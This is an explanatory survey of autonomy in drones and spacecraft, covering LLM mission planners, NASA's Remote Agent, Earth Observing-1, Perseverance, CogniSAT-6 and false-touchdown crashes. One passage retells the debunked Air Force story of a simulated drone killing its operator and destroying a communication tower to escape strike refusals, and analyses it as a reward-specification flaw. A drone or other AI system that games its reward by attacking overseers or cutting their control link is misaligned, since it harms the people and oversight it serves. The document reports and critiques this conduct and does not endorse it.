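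Tests in 500 simulated scenarios compared the language model's choice of manoeuvres with an allowed series picked at random. With the trained waypoint model, the optimiser found a trajectory in 90.2% of scenarios using the language model and 91.6% using random manoeuvres. With a simple rule for placing waypoints instead, the rates were 65.2% and 75.2%, so the waypoint model was responsible for the high success rate.

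The language model was meant to improve the match with the operator's priorities. For each scenario, the researchers compared the trajectories from all four combinations of methods. The full system beat the other three on both of the operator's top two priorities in 18.0% of scenarios, compared with 13.0% for a baseline that used random manoeuvres and the same waypoint model. That is about 1.4 times the baseline rate. The paper reports about 1.5 times, but its figure also covers a comparison based on the priorities in the model's own explanations. The rates for beating the others on only one of the two priorities were almost equal, at 44.0% and 42.2%. The overall gain is small, given that the baseline ignores the operator's ranking. In 47.6% of scenarios, the model's explanation matched only one of the top two priorities.

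The second system accepts commands in English. In an example from *OrbitTAMP* (Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues, 2026), the operator commands the spacecraft to drift towards the target, spend one orbit near it and then withdraw. The operator wants to finish within five orbits and cares more about saving fuel than about good observations. The command sets the length of the middle phase but not of the other two.

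OrbitTAMP's mission format has fields for preferences, hard constraints, manoeuvres, their durations, total time and waypoints. A language model fills in only what the operator stated and marks the rest ⊥, meaning undecided. In one example, the three durations start as ⊥, 1 and ⊥. Planning software then replaces each ⊥, with 2.5 and 1.5 orbits respectively, but it cannot change the 1. An operator can compare the two versions to see which decisions the software made.

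To test the language model, the researchers used templates to turn 300 specifications into commands, so they knew the correct specification for each command. They used 100 commands to develop the prompt, 100 to test the model on new missions in the same style, and 100 to test it on an unfamiliar, clipped style that resembled radio messages. The table shows how often each method recovered the whole specification exactly.

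| Method | Development | New missions | Radio style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra (large commercial model) | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (small model) | 75% | 78% | 70% |
| Ministral3-8B (small model) | 70% | 70% | 71% |
| Hand-written rules | 92% | 92% | 57% |

The hand-written rules beat both small models until the style of the commands changed. GPT-5.6 Terra did equally well on all three sets, but the templates covered only manoeuvres that the system supports, and real operators' commands may be less tidy. Without the mission format, the same model rarely produced a trajectory that matched the command, partly because it reached the limit on answer length for 44% to 69% of commands.

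An automatic checker sent faulty specifications back to Qwen for correction. Two rounds of correction raised Qwen's score on the development commands from 75% to 88%, and further rounds did not improve it. Most of the remaining errors were valid specifications of the wrong mission, which the checker could not detect.

The optimiser cannot detect these errors either. When the hand-written rules interpreted the radio-style commands, 85 out of 100 led to a trajectory, but only 60 of those did what the operator had asked. The other 25 met the safety constraints while carrying out the wrong mission. An operator can also set the size of the keep-out zone in the command, but if the language model misses a request for 50 m, the optimiser will enforce the default, which was 30 m in the example above. The optimiser's guarantee also depends on a simplified model of orbital motion, and it checks for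 collisions only at sampled times.

In *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations*, Ellis, Tran and colleagues (2026) also used simulation to test plans for an underwater vehicle. Their language models use an ontology, which is a structured database of the vehicle's equipment, the requirements of each type of mission and the conditions for each action. Separate models check whether a mission is feasible for the vehicle, draft the plan and carry it out by calling ready-made robot functions.

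The researchers ran each planning test five times with each of three models. For a simple inspection of a structure, the best model, GPT-OSS, produced a valid plan every time. When the mission also included testing the structure's anodes, metal parts that protect it from corrosion, only two of GPT-OSS's five plans would have completed it, and none of the other models' would have.

They also measured how much the ontology helped the models judge what a vehicle could do. One vehicle could do the inspection but had no arm for testing anodes. GPT-OSS judged it correctly in all five runs, but in only two when the list of mission requirements was removed. The models were often overconfident, declaring the vehicle fit for the whole mission.

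Part of the difficulty was the wording of the request, which was for an inspection to "identify anodes which can then be tested". The researchers suspect that GPT-OSS sometimes took this to mean that nobody had requested the test. They attribute this to over-reasoning, but the wording does allow that reading, and asking the operator would have resolved the ambiguity.

This system has no counterpart to the optimiser, and Ellis and colleagues describe no formal safety step. Safety depends on the operator, who can revise the plan and approve or edit each action, so an operator who approves actions without checking them can let errors through. When the models carried out one four-step inspection plan, GPT-OSS needed no corrections from the operator, but Qwen2.5 needed 3.4 on average.

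### Goals given as a score

Designers can also express a goal as a score that software learns to maximise. The best-known example involving a drone is a story that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London in 2023. In the story, trainers used a simulation to teach a drone to attack surface-to-air missile sites, and an operator approved or refused each strike. Verdict's *Claim that drone chose to kill its operator denied* quotes Hamilton as saying that the drone "got its points by killing that threat", so it killed the operator who was refusing some of the strikes. The trainers then took away points for killing the operator. According to DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023), the drone in the story then destroyed the communication tower that carried the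 operator's orders.

None of this happened, even in simulation. An update to The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test* reports that Hamilton told the Society he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* dates the Society's correction to 2 June 2023. On the same day, an Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had run any such simulation, as Demarest reported in *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023).

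To illustrate the story with invented numbers, suppose the drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys, and the operator refuses three strikes out of ten. Obeying earns 70 points, while killing the operator and striking all ten sites earns 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator cuts that to 50, so obeying now scores higher. But destroying the tower and striking all ten sites still earns 100, because the designers didn't think to penalise it. They could penalise that too, but they would still have to anticipate every other way of blocking a refusal.

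The story also assumes, without saying so, that the drone can fire without approval. If it needed approval for every strike, killing the operator or cutting the link would leave it with no permitted strikes and no points. The missing constraint is that the drone must never fire without a current approval, or G (fire → approved) in temporal logic. This protects the operator and the tower without mentioning them, because the drone no longer gains anything by attacking them. The constraint works best as a fixed rule outside the scoring, because a large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty.

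The story is not evidence about how real drones behave, because nobody trained a system to see whether it would discover this strategy, or how often. For that to happen, the simulation would have to let the drone attack its own operator and tower, and the drone would have to learn that doing so stopped the refusals. Hamilton said that the Air Force didn't need to run the experiment "to realize that this is a plausible outcome", but that is an expert's judgement, and only an experiment could have tested it.

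## How the vehicle plans and carries out its mission

A goal doesn't specify the steps, so software on the vehicle has to choose them, carry them out and choose again when one fails. In May 1999, NASA used Remote Agent to do this, making it the first AI system to control a spacecraft. It ran on Deep Space 1, a probe built to test 12 new technologies, including an ion engine, which produces little thrust but can run for days. NASA gave Remote Agent only two goals, which were to spend an hour a day working out the probe's orbit and to run the engine for at most 12 hours.

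### From two goals to a stream of commands

Remote Agent had four modules, which Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000) describe in *Remote Agent Experiment*.

| Module | Receives | Does | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission manager | Long-term goals from people; the expected state from the executive | Selects the goals for the next few days | Goals and starting state, to the planner |
| Planner | Goals and starting state | Schedules tasks that achieve the goals | A plan with flexible times, to the executive |
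| Executive | The plan; diagnoses | Breaks tasks into commands and checks the results | Commands, to the flight software; requests for repairs or a new plan |
| Diagnosis module | Copies of commands; sensor readings | Estimates the condition of each component | Diagnoses and suggested repairs, to the executive |

The mission manager could hold goals for an entire mission, but it gave the planner only a few days' worth at a time. Planning effort typically grows exponentially with the number of goals, according to Pell, Sawyer and colleagues in *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, and nobody can predict months ahead which parts will be working.

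The planner used a model of the spacecraft that listed what each task required. Working out the orbit required pictures of asteroids, so the planner got a selection of asteroids from the navigation software and added tasks to photograph them. The camera had to stay pointed at each asteroid while photographing it, so the planner added a turn, and the attitude control software supplied the turn's duration. The ion engine needed 2,416 W and a steady heading while it ran, and it had to be on standby immediately before and after. The spacecraft could not take pictures while the engine was running.

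The planner started with an incomplete plan and kept adding tasks and time limits until the plan met every requirement. When it reached a dead end, it backtracked, undoing its latest choice and trying another. For example, suppose an hour is free for photographing one asteroid. Turning to it takes 25 minutes, the pictures take 20 and turning back takes another 25, for a total of 70 minutes. The planner then tries an asteroid whose turns take 15 minutes each, which brings the total down to 50. If nothing fit, the planner could reject a low-priority goal.

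This kind of search can be slow because it always revisits the latest choice first. If the problem is an early choice, such as when to start the engine, the planner may try many later choices before it returns to the early one. On the probe's 20 MHz processor, a plan took 50 to 90 minutes to generate, so each plan could include time for generating the next.

The finished plan had parallel timelines for the engine, the camera, the probe's attitude and so on. The executive ran each timeline in its own thread, a part of a program that runs alongside other parts. It turned "take navigation pictures" into a series of camera commands and checked throughout that the camera stayed on. The plan gave ranges for start and end times, so if a repair delayed one task, the executive could push later tasks back without requesting a new plan.

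The diagnosis module, called Livingstone, predicted which sensor readings should follow each command. If the actual readings differed, it searched for the most likely combination of working and failed components that would explain them, then for the least demanding repair. It could sometimes recommend a repair without an exact diagnosis. For example, if the probe's attitude drifted in a way that meant one of two thruster valves had stuck shut, changing the control mode would solve the problem whichever valve it was.

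A repair also had to suit the rest of the spacecraft. The same electronics board controlled the swivelling of the engine and the solar panels, so resetting it to fix the engine would briefly cut off control of the panels.

### The stuck camera switch

The team could not count on a real failure during the experiment, so they simulated some by feeding Remote Agent false readings. In one test, the camera's power switch appeared to be stuck on. The response went through both levels of Remote Agent's fault handling:

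1. The plan called for the camera to go off after a round of navigation pictures, and the executive issued the command.
2. Livingstone predicted that the switch would read "off". It still read "on", so Livingstone diagnosed a failure and suggested a repair, such as trying the command again.
3. The repairs failed. Livingstone eventually classed the switch as permanently stuck and had nothing more to suggest.
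4. The executive abandoned the task, discarded the rest of the plan and put the spacecraft on standby.
5. The planner received the current state from the executive and the goals from the mission manager. It made a new plan that left the camera on.
6. The executive took the spacecraft off standby and started the new plan.

Up to step 3 the original plan was still valid, because it had enough slack for a few repair attempts. Replanning was much more disruptive, because the probe had to wait on standby while the planner worked. A conventional spacecraft would usually have waited for people to step in instead. Bernard and colleagues note that engineers traditionally designed only critical sequences, such as Cassini's entry into orbit around Saturn, to continue through many kinds of fault.

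The simulated fault also had a practical use. Two months before the flight, the Deep Space 1 project told the team not to switch the camera off, because of concerns about its temperature. The team then left the fault in place for the whole run so that Remote Agent would never turn the camera off.

### The flight in May 1999

The team had intended to build confidence with a 12-hour run, using a plan made on the ground, before a longer run with planning on board. On 6 May an unrelated fault put Deep Space 1 into safe mode, and recovery took about a week. The project was also preparing for an asteroid encounter in July, which left only one week for the experiment, so it skipped the 12-hour run and went straight to a two-day one.

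Remote Agent took control on Monday 17 May. As the planner worked on its first plan, the team saw it backtracking far more than it had in a ground rehearsal the day before, when conditions were supposed to be practically identical. In *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues trace the difference to a file of asteroid goals that differed between the spacecraft and the ground. The planner was solving a slightly different problem, and it found a correct plan.

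Nayak and colleagues count this as evidence that the planner could handle late changes to its goals. That seems fair, but it also shows how hard the planner was to supervise, because people watching it could see that something was different but could not tell whether it was wrong.

The run continued through the camera fault, the new plan, the turns towards asteroids and the start of the ion engine. Around 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team realised that Remote Agent had not commanded the engine to stop when it should have. The plan had stalled, though the software was still running and the spacecraft was in no apparent danger. The team used the executive's low-level commands to gather information and then ended the run. They estimated that they had met 70% of the experiment's objectives.

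By late afternoon they had found the cause. The executive's code lacked a critical section, a stretch of code that one thread must finish before another can interfere. This left two threads in a race, and if the wrong one won, each would wait for a signal from the other, a situation called a deadlock. Neither thread could continue, so the plan never reached the command to stop the engine. The same race had occurred thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock.

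The team wrote a patch and, overnight, designed and tested a six-hour run to cover the remaining 30% of the objectives. On Wednesday the project accepted the new run but declined to upload the patch because it had not been tested enough. The patch would have changed the software that carried out every task, while the new run mostly changed what Remote Agent had to do. The deadlock was also unlikely to recur within six hours, and the team had prepared a procedure in case it did.

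The six-hour run took place on Friday 21 May. When the ion engine was due to start, a message about its state was lost between the flight software and Remote Agent. Without confirmation, Remote Agent stopped sending start-up commands, and its estimate of the engine's state no longer matched the actual state. The mismatch was harmless, and the run achieved its remaining objectives. Bernard and colleagues say that nobody determined why the message was lost, but that sending such messages repeatedly would have avoided the problem.

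NASA's final report that Remote Agent met 100% of its objectives was accurate, but the figure doesn't measure reliability, because the objectives were abilities to demonstrate, such as replanning after a failure. In five days, Remote Agent once failed to stop the engine and once lost track of its state.

### Keeping people in control

Either the ground team or the probe's own fault protection could disable Remote Agent completely with a single command. A small program in the ordinary flight software carried all messages to and from Remote Agent. When it received the command, it cut off communication with Remote Agent and then stopped it. Nayak and colleagues say this helped convince the project that controllers could easily take back control of the spacecraft.

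An autonomous system can be switched off safely only if something else can fly the vehicle. Remote Agent ran on top of conventional flight software, which could keep the probe safe without it. The team set Remote Agent to respond to faults slightly earlier than the conventional fault protection. If Remote Agent failed to solve a problem in time, the fault protection would shut it down and deal with the problem.

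Operators could also leave Remote Agent running and give it less to decide. Pell and colleagues, writing before the flight, describe several levels of command. The experiment used only part of this design.

| What people send | What the spacecraft still decides |
|---|---|
| Goals | Tasks, times and commands |
| A partial plan | The missing tasks, plus times and commands |
| A complete plan made on the ground | Exact times, commands and repairs |
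| A file of timed commands | Almost nothing |

Operators could mix these levels within a mission. Pell and colleagues give the example of a partly opened solar panel, which operators might want to shake loose by turning the spacecraft faster than the planner would normally allow. They could put the turn in a file of commands and have the planner schedule the file as a single task. The planner would have no information about the file's contents, so operators would have to make sure that the spacecraft wasn't taking a picture during the turn. They could also send commands for immediate execution, but these ran alongside the spacecraft's other activities with no check for conflicts.

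Operators could overrule a diagnosis too. If they suspected that a data recorder was wearing out, they could declare it unusable to save it for an important observation, then declare it usable again.

Commanding the spacecraft was harder than commanding a conventional probe because operators no longer knew exactly what it was doing at a given moment. A new setting that made turns slower, for example, could ruin a plan already under way. The surest way to prevent this was to force the spacecraft into standby first, but that interrupted everything else and could mean losing observations.

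### Earth Observing-1 chooses what to photograph

People had given Remote Agent all its main goals. NASA's next major step was software that could add its own goals after analyzing the data. That software, the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, began running in January 2004 on Earth Observing-1, a satellite in orbit since 2000. In *Operational Lessons Learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*, Sherwood, Chien and colleagues explain the software's cycle using Mount Etna as an example.

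People send a list of targets, including the volcano Etna. The onboard planner, CASPER, schedules a picture, and the satellite takes it. Software then counts the unusually hot pixels and compares the count with that from an earlier picture. If there is fresh lava, the satellite sends the picture to Earth, and the software can set a goal to photograph Etna again. If nothing has changed, the software can discard the picture and set a goal for the next target on the list. CASPER adds the new goal to the plan, the executive carries it out, and the cycle repeats.

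The detection algorithms were fairly simple. Most compared brightness in a few bands of the spectrum with fixed thresholds, using only 12 of the camera's 220 bands. Clouds or thick smoke could make the flood algorithm fail.

Unlike Remote Agent, CASPER repaired an existing plan, removing one conflict after another, and kept updating it as the satellite flew. This suited a satellite whose goals changed after almost any picture. Planning one observation still took about eight minutes, because the processor was slow and the experiment could use only about half of its capacity.

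Each observation involved over 78 activities, and the satellite made more than 100 observations a week, so a detailed weekly plan would not have fitted in memory. CASPER therefore planned the week in outline and only the next 24 hours in detail. The team also gave up some flexibility to make planning faster. A camera heater might need 30 to 60 seconds to warm up, but the model always set aside 60, so CASPER didn't have to work out the warm-up time.

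The first complete cycle ran in April 2004. By the time of the paper, the software had planned over 2,000 pictures on board, and more than 200 experiments had used what it found in one picture to trigger another observation. The savings in data were large.

| Subject | Data collected | Data sent to Earth | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes | 33,750 MB | 294 MB | 115 times |
| Ice | 38,100 MB | 304 MB | 125 times |
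| Floods | 25,500 MB | 239 MB | 106 times |
| Total | 97,350 MB | 837 MB | 116 times |

Sherwood and colleagues describe this as a more than hundredfold increase in science return for the amount of data sent. That holds only if the discarded data had little value, and nobody can check the pictures that the satellite deleted. They also value the extra science at $21.6 million a year, but they assume a tenfold gain in science and a price of $1,000 per picture. The labour saving is easier to believe. The mission manager estimated that the onboard software and accompanying ground automation cut the annual cost of the ground operations team from $2.5 million to $1 million.

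The experiment began as a trial but became the satellite's standard planning software. According to JPL, its onboard analysis ran from 2004 to 2017, about 13 years, compared with a few days for Remote Agent.

### What Perseverance decides for itself

Rover teams accepted onboard decisions more slowly, starting with small ones. In 2007, according to JPL, engineers proposed two additions to the rovers Spirit and Opportunity: AEGIS, which picks out rocks for the rover's instruments to study, and CASPER, the planner already in use on Earth Observing-1. The mission approved AEGIS, which came into use in 2010, and turned down CASPER. It may have treated them differently because a poor choice by AEGIS wastes an observation, while a poor schedule can affect everything the rover does that day.

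Perseverance also uses AEGIS to aim its SuperCam laser at rocks that match criteria set by scientists. The rover can therefore study these rocks straight after a drive, before anyone on Earth has seen where it stopped. Its autonomy is also limited when it drives, because people choose the destination.

The scheduler the rover has used since October 2023 has wider authority. People still choose the activities and mark them as mandatory, optional or for communication. They also set limits on the battery's charge, including how much must remain for the next plan. JPL says that within those limits the scheduler decides when activities run, when the rover sleeps and when it heats its equipment, and that it can merge heating periods for different activities.

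Ordinary events can trigger a new schedule. JPL (2025) lists the start of a plan, the rover waking up, an activity failing, and an activity ending earlier or later than expected by more than a set amount. A timer can also trigger one. Suppose a drive ends 40 minutes early on a warm afternoon, and the battery has charge to spare because the motors needed less heating than the team had allowed for. The planner can bring forward the next activity, fit in an optional one, or let the rover sleep. *Rollout of the Simple Planner* (Waldram, 2025) gives the same kinds of surprise as the reason for the system, including changes in temperature and battery performance.

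These surprises are common because people plan cautiously. On Curiosity, which did not have this scheduler, activities used on average 28% less than their plans allowed.

Unlike Remote Agent's planner, Perseverance's does not backtrack, according to JPL (2025). An activity that could run at any time may therefore take the only hour of good light, leaving none for a picture that needed it. For some plans, operators on the ground have to think about the order in which the planner will consider activities. Without backtracking, though, the planner can't get stuck trying one combination after another, and a person can follow how it arrived at a schedule.

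The known gain from Perseverance's planner is over 10% in science productivity. This is much smaller than Earth Observing-1's 116-fold saving, but the two figures measure different things. Perseverance's planner fits more activities into the same day, and it doesn't select which results to keep.

### Satellites that look ahead

Earth Observing-1 could respond to a picture only on a later pass. In the summer of 2025, a much smaller satellite, CogniSAT-6, began responding within the same pass. The method, called dynamic targeting, was first used to avoid clouds. *Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) describes how the satellite, which orbits at 500 km, tilts forward and photographs the ground it is about to cross. Looking 50 degrees ahead gives it 90 seconds before it passes over that ground, and looking 40 degrees ahead gives it 60.

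As the satellite swings back to look down, a neural network marks the clouds in the picture. The software averages the result along the direction of flight to give each strip of ground a cloudiness score. It then finds the clearest group of neighbouring strips that the camera can cover. Suppose five strips score 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, and the camera covers two. The four possible pairs add up to 1.4, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, so the software selects the third pair. It looks up the matching angle in a table supplied from the ground, and the satellite rolls to that angle and takes its picture.

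The table has to allow for the Earth's rotation. At the equator, the ground can move almost 42 km sideways in 90 seconds, so a satellite that ignored this could photograph the wrong place. Colour pictures taken at such a steep angle also came out misaligned, and the team switched to a single band for the clouds.

CogniSAT-6 had completed eight tests by the end of August 2025. They showed that a satellite with no separate camera for looking ahead can complete the whole process in the time available. They did not establish how many more useful pictures a mission would get. The satellite chose only one angle, after people had already decided where to look and what counted as a bad picture.

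Volcanic plumes would be a harder target. *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025) reports that plume measurements become far more useful when the software recognises plumes well, but it also notes that few spacecraft have sensors that can turn fast enough. As of July 2025, cloud avoidance was the only use tested in orbit on CogniSAT-6. JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* suggests that a satellite could also find a rare type of ice storm and keep a radar pointed at it for six to eight minutes.

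JPL also wants satellites to pass tasks to one another. In its FAME (Federated Autonomous Measurement) demonstration, one satellite might detect an eruption and others turn to observe it within minutes. The satellites belong to different organisations, so no central planner controls them all. According to JPL, a user requests a result, and the system divides the work into observations and processing for suitable satellites. Ubotica, which supplies CogniSAT-6's AI software, expected flights to begin with six spacecraft in summer 2026. Boucher, in the trade publication SpaceQ, reported plans for seven by spring 2026 and 20 by late 2027, with hopes for 60 by mid-2028. So far, the evidence from orbit comes mainly from single satellites.

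### A drone finds a crane in its way

A drone has even less time to replan than CogniSAT-6. Suppose the warehouse drone is making its first pass over the roof at 4 m per second when its depth camera detects a repair crane 15 m ahead. The crane wasn't there when the crew wrote the mission file. Designs vary, but a typical response goes as follows:

1. The software divides the space around the drone into small cubes and marks those that contain the crane as occupied. It also marks the cubes within 2 m of the crane, to allow for the drone's width and errors in its position.
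2. It checks the planned path against this map and finds that the path is blocked.
3. It works out how long it has. If the drone can slow down by 2 m per second every second, it needs 4 m to stop. With the 2 m margin, that leaves 9 m, or a little over two seconds, to find another path before it has to brake.
4. It searches for a way to rejoin the original path 30 m ahead, beyond the crane. A common method, A* (pronounced "A star"), explores cubes in order of the distance flown to reach them plus the straight-line distance still to go, so it tries the most promising routes first.
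5. Passing 5 m to the south would make the route 31.6 m long, but it would cross the geofence around the playground. The software treats the fenced area as occupied too. It chooses a route 8 m to the north, which is 34 m long and adds one second to the flight.
6. The drone follows the new route while the software repeats the process several times a second, because more of the crane may come into view. If it finds no route, the drone stops and hovers, and a contingency rule applies.

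Remote Agent spent an hour or more on a plan because it had to coordinate taking pictures, turning and running the engine. The drone can plan in two seconds because its search covers only the path to the next waypoint. It cannot move the waypoint, cross the geofence or abandon the survey.

Even this small change can affect the result. The camera takes a picture every 8 m, so about four pictures will show ground north of the planned line. The drone will still report success, as it would with rain on the lens.

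A drone with a task network could handle the detour better. If each picture task required the drone to be over the planned line, the tasks due during the detour would fail, and the planner could schedule another attempt from the far side of the crane if the battery allowed. This would change the order and length of the mission as well as the path. Some researchers want to go further, and the kind of planning that Tian and colleagues describe allows intermediate objectives and strategies to change during the flight. A drone that was told what the pictures were for, and was allowed to serve that purpose in another way, might then photograph the roof from the side instead.

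## When the vehicle misreads its own situation

The drone's detour around the crane works only if its software has the right positions for both the crane and the drone. The software turns its estimate of the drone's state into yes-or-no judgements, such as "landed", that trigger its rules. If a judgement is false, even a correct rule produces the wrong action. For example, a rule that cuts the engines after touchdown is sensible, but it destroys the aircraft if the software judges that it has landed while it is still at 60 m.

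The Global Hawk in the 1999 taxi accident followed a wrong value in its mission plan. In the accidents below, the instructions could have worked if the vehicle had been where its software calculated it was.

### From readings to an estimate

Every sensor has weaknesses. Satellite navigation works almost anywhere under open sky, but its altitude can be several metres off. A barometer infers altitude from air pressure, which also changes with the weather. A laser altimeter, a simple form of lidar, times a pulse of light to the ground and back. It is very accurate at low height, but cloud or dust can reflect the pulse before it reaches the ground. An inertial measurement unit, or IMU, measures rotation and acceleration many times a second. Software adds up these measurements to get attitude and speed, so their errors accumulate.

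The usual way to combine sensors is to predict and then correct. The software predicts the current state from the last estimate and the vehicle's motion. When a new measurement arrives, it moves the prediction part of the way towards it:

**new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)**

K is a number between 0 and 1, and it is higher when the sensor is more reliable than the prediction. The Kalman filter, the standard method, calculates K from the expected errors of the sensor and the prediction. Suppose the warehouse drone is descending at 1 m per second from an estimated height of 10 m. A tenth of a second later, the prediction is 9.9 m. If the laser measures 9.5 m and K is 0.25, the estimate moves a quarter of the way from the prediction to the measurement, to 9.8 m.

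If rain reflects the pulse early and the laser measures 0.5 m, the same formula gives 7.55 m. After ten such readings in a row, the estimate falls below 1 m, although the drone is still about 9 m up. Designers therefore often add a gate, which discards any measurement too far from the prediction, say by more than 2 m. The gate would discard the false readings from the rain, but it would also discard a correct reading when the drone crossed the edge of a roof and the surface below it was suddenly 8 m lower.

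### Three false touchdowns

To detect that a drone has landed, software might require a height below 1 m for a tenth of a second and a jolt from the accelerometers. It then often latches the result, so "landed" stays true even if the readings change. The latch prevents a small bounce from being read as flight, which could restart the propellers, but it also means that a brief false reading can still have an effect a minute later.

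The table compares three accidents in which software declared a touchdown too early. For Mars Polar Lander, this is only the most probable explanation.

| | Mars Polar Lander, 1999 | Watchkeeper WK031, 2014 | Two Amazon MK30s, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False signal | Leg sensors, triggered as the legs unfolded | Motion caused by turbulence | Altitude from lidar |
| Rule | After touchdown, stop the engines | After touchdown, push the nose down | After touchdown, stop the propellers |
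| Missing cross-check | Altitude | A reliable height from another sensor | A different kind of touchdown sensor |
| Fix | Write known false signals into the requirements and test for them | Correct the landing software | Combine several sensor inputs |

NASA lost contact with Mars Polar Lander during its descent on 3 December 1999. A magnetic sensor in each of its three legs was supposed to detect the ground. Tests on similar hardware showed that the sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, which happened while the lander was still on its parachute. The software accepted any signal that lasted for two consecutive readings, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*. Dr. Dobb's reports that the software probably began to use the sensor data at 40 m, found a touchdown already recorded and shut down the engines. The lander would then have hit the surface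 at 22 m per second.

At that moment, the software had an altitude reading of 40 m and a touchdown signal. Both could not be right, but no rule compared them. The engineers knew about such false signals and had required the software to ignore them, but the requirement didn't describe them specifically, so the software's designers didn't properly allow for them. A leg-deployment test might have exposed the problem, but the team did not repeat the full test after correcting the wiring, according to NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001).

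The lander sent no data during its descent, so nobody can confirm this account. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) also assesses many other possible failures, including a heatshield that did not separate and a landing site that the craft could not survive. The House testimony calls the evidence for an early engine shutdown compelling but does not rule out other causes.

### Watchkeeper

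Watchkeeper is a British Army reconnaissance drone that weighs up to 500 kg. Its forerunner had a mechanical switch on the main landing gear to detect the ground. Some of these switches had failed, and Watchkeeper had to land on rough strips that would make damage more likely, so its maker, Thales, replaced the switch with software. Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) sets out the logic:

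1. When the laser altimeters measure less than 1 m, the software opens a "ground touch window".
2. While the window is open, the software looks for a mix of vertical acceleration and nose-down rotation, as happens when the main wheels hit and the nosewheel drops. It records this as a ground touch.
3. If the aircraft bounces, the software waits for the bounce to end. It then latches the judgement "on ground".
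4. The tail surfaces push the nose down so that the nosewheel can grip and steer.

If the aircraft has not reached its landing roll within 2.8 seconds of the first low laser readings, the software aborts the landing and the aircraft goes around.

On 16 October 2014 a civilian crew was bringing the drone WK031 back to West Wales Airport because of forecast thunderstorms. They worried that its laser altimeters would perform badly over a wet runway. As FlightGlobal recounts from the official inquiry, they switched off the abort for height discrepancies and then selected "master override", which blocks every automatic abort. Turbulence caused the drone to register a false touchdown at 10 to 15 ft (3 to 4.6 m), and it pitched into the runway. The control station displayed a successful landing, but the crew learned of the crash from a call on the airport's tower frequency.

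That height is well above the usual 1 m limit, possibly because of the master override. With the override on, if the lasers fail or disagree late in the approach, the software ignores both and opens the window at 20 m to allow for errors in GPS height. Turbulence anywhere in the last 20 m can then count as a touchdown. This presumably happened to WK031. If so, a precaution against bad laser readings removed the height check that would have kept the window closed.

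The Army resumed flying in March 2015, and on 2 November a second Watchkeeper, WK006, crashed at Boscombe Down in southern England. The inquiry's record is detailed enough to reconstruct the final approach almost second by second.

| Seconds before impact | Actual height | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 362 ft (110 m) | Cloud reflects the lasers, which read 0.34 m and 0.94 m; the window opens |
| 61 | Descending | The aircraft pitches down towards its glide path, and the software records a ground touch |
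| 59 | Descending | The 2.8-second limit expires, but master override blocks the abort |
| 58 | 325 ft (99 m) | The software latches "on ground" |
| 22 | 136 ft (41 m) | The software finds that the lasers disagree and disqualifies both |
| 1 | 23 ft (7 m) | The tail surfaces push the nose down |
| 0 | 0 | The aircraft hits the runway at a nose-down angle of 35 degrees |

At 136 ft the software correctly rejected the laser readings, but it kept the conclusion it had based on them. According to the inquiry, quoted in The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016), the software did not compare the laser readings with barometric or GPS height when the lasers first came on. Either comparison would have exposed an error of about 110 m, even if the barometric or GPS height was itself off by tens of metres.

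The 2.8-second limit had caught the same problem on the two previous approaches, and the drone had gone around. The crew saw a "land status timeout" message each time and, on the second approach, a brief "air jump" message, which meant that the software had sensed a bounce. After a discussion with the officer who had authorised the flight, they selected master override to make sure the drone would land. Since 2013, Thales had restricted landings at West Wales when there was cloud at this point in the approach, but it had not told the Army's operators at Boscombe Down.

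Air Marshal Dick Garwood, head of the Defence Safety Authority, called for corrected software. The inquiry panel considered that flying with the existing logic carried an undefined risk unless someone could show that no other conditions would produce a false ground touch. This standard is demanding but sensible, because turbulence and cloud had already caused errors in the same logic in different ways.

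### Amazon's two drones

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones were returning to a landing pad at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. One stopped its propellers at 217 ft (66 m), and four minutes later the other did the same at 183 ft (56 m). Both crashed, and no one was injured.

*Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (Claims Journal, 2025), a Bloomberg report, attributes the crashes to false lidar readings in light rain, after a software update had made the sensors more susceptible to errors in rain. It cites documents from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents. But *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* (FLYING) reports that the board's final report recorded no rain in the area that day.

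The software's role is clearer. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of NTSB record WPR25LA063, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to the loss of engine power. It does not mention rain or missing switches. It lists the weather as good enough to fly by sight, but that does not rule out light rain.

The main dispute is over the switches. Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath that pushed in when it touched the ground. According to one of Bloomberg's anonymous sources, the MK27 confirmed a landing if two of its three sensors (the lidar and the two prongs) agreed. Amazon removed the prongs from the MK30. A spokesperson called Bloomberg's report "misleading" and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She also said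 that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 was safer than its predecessors.

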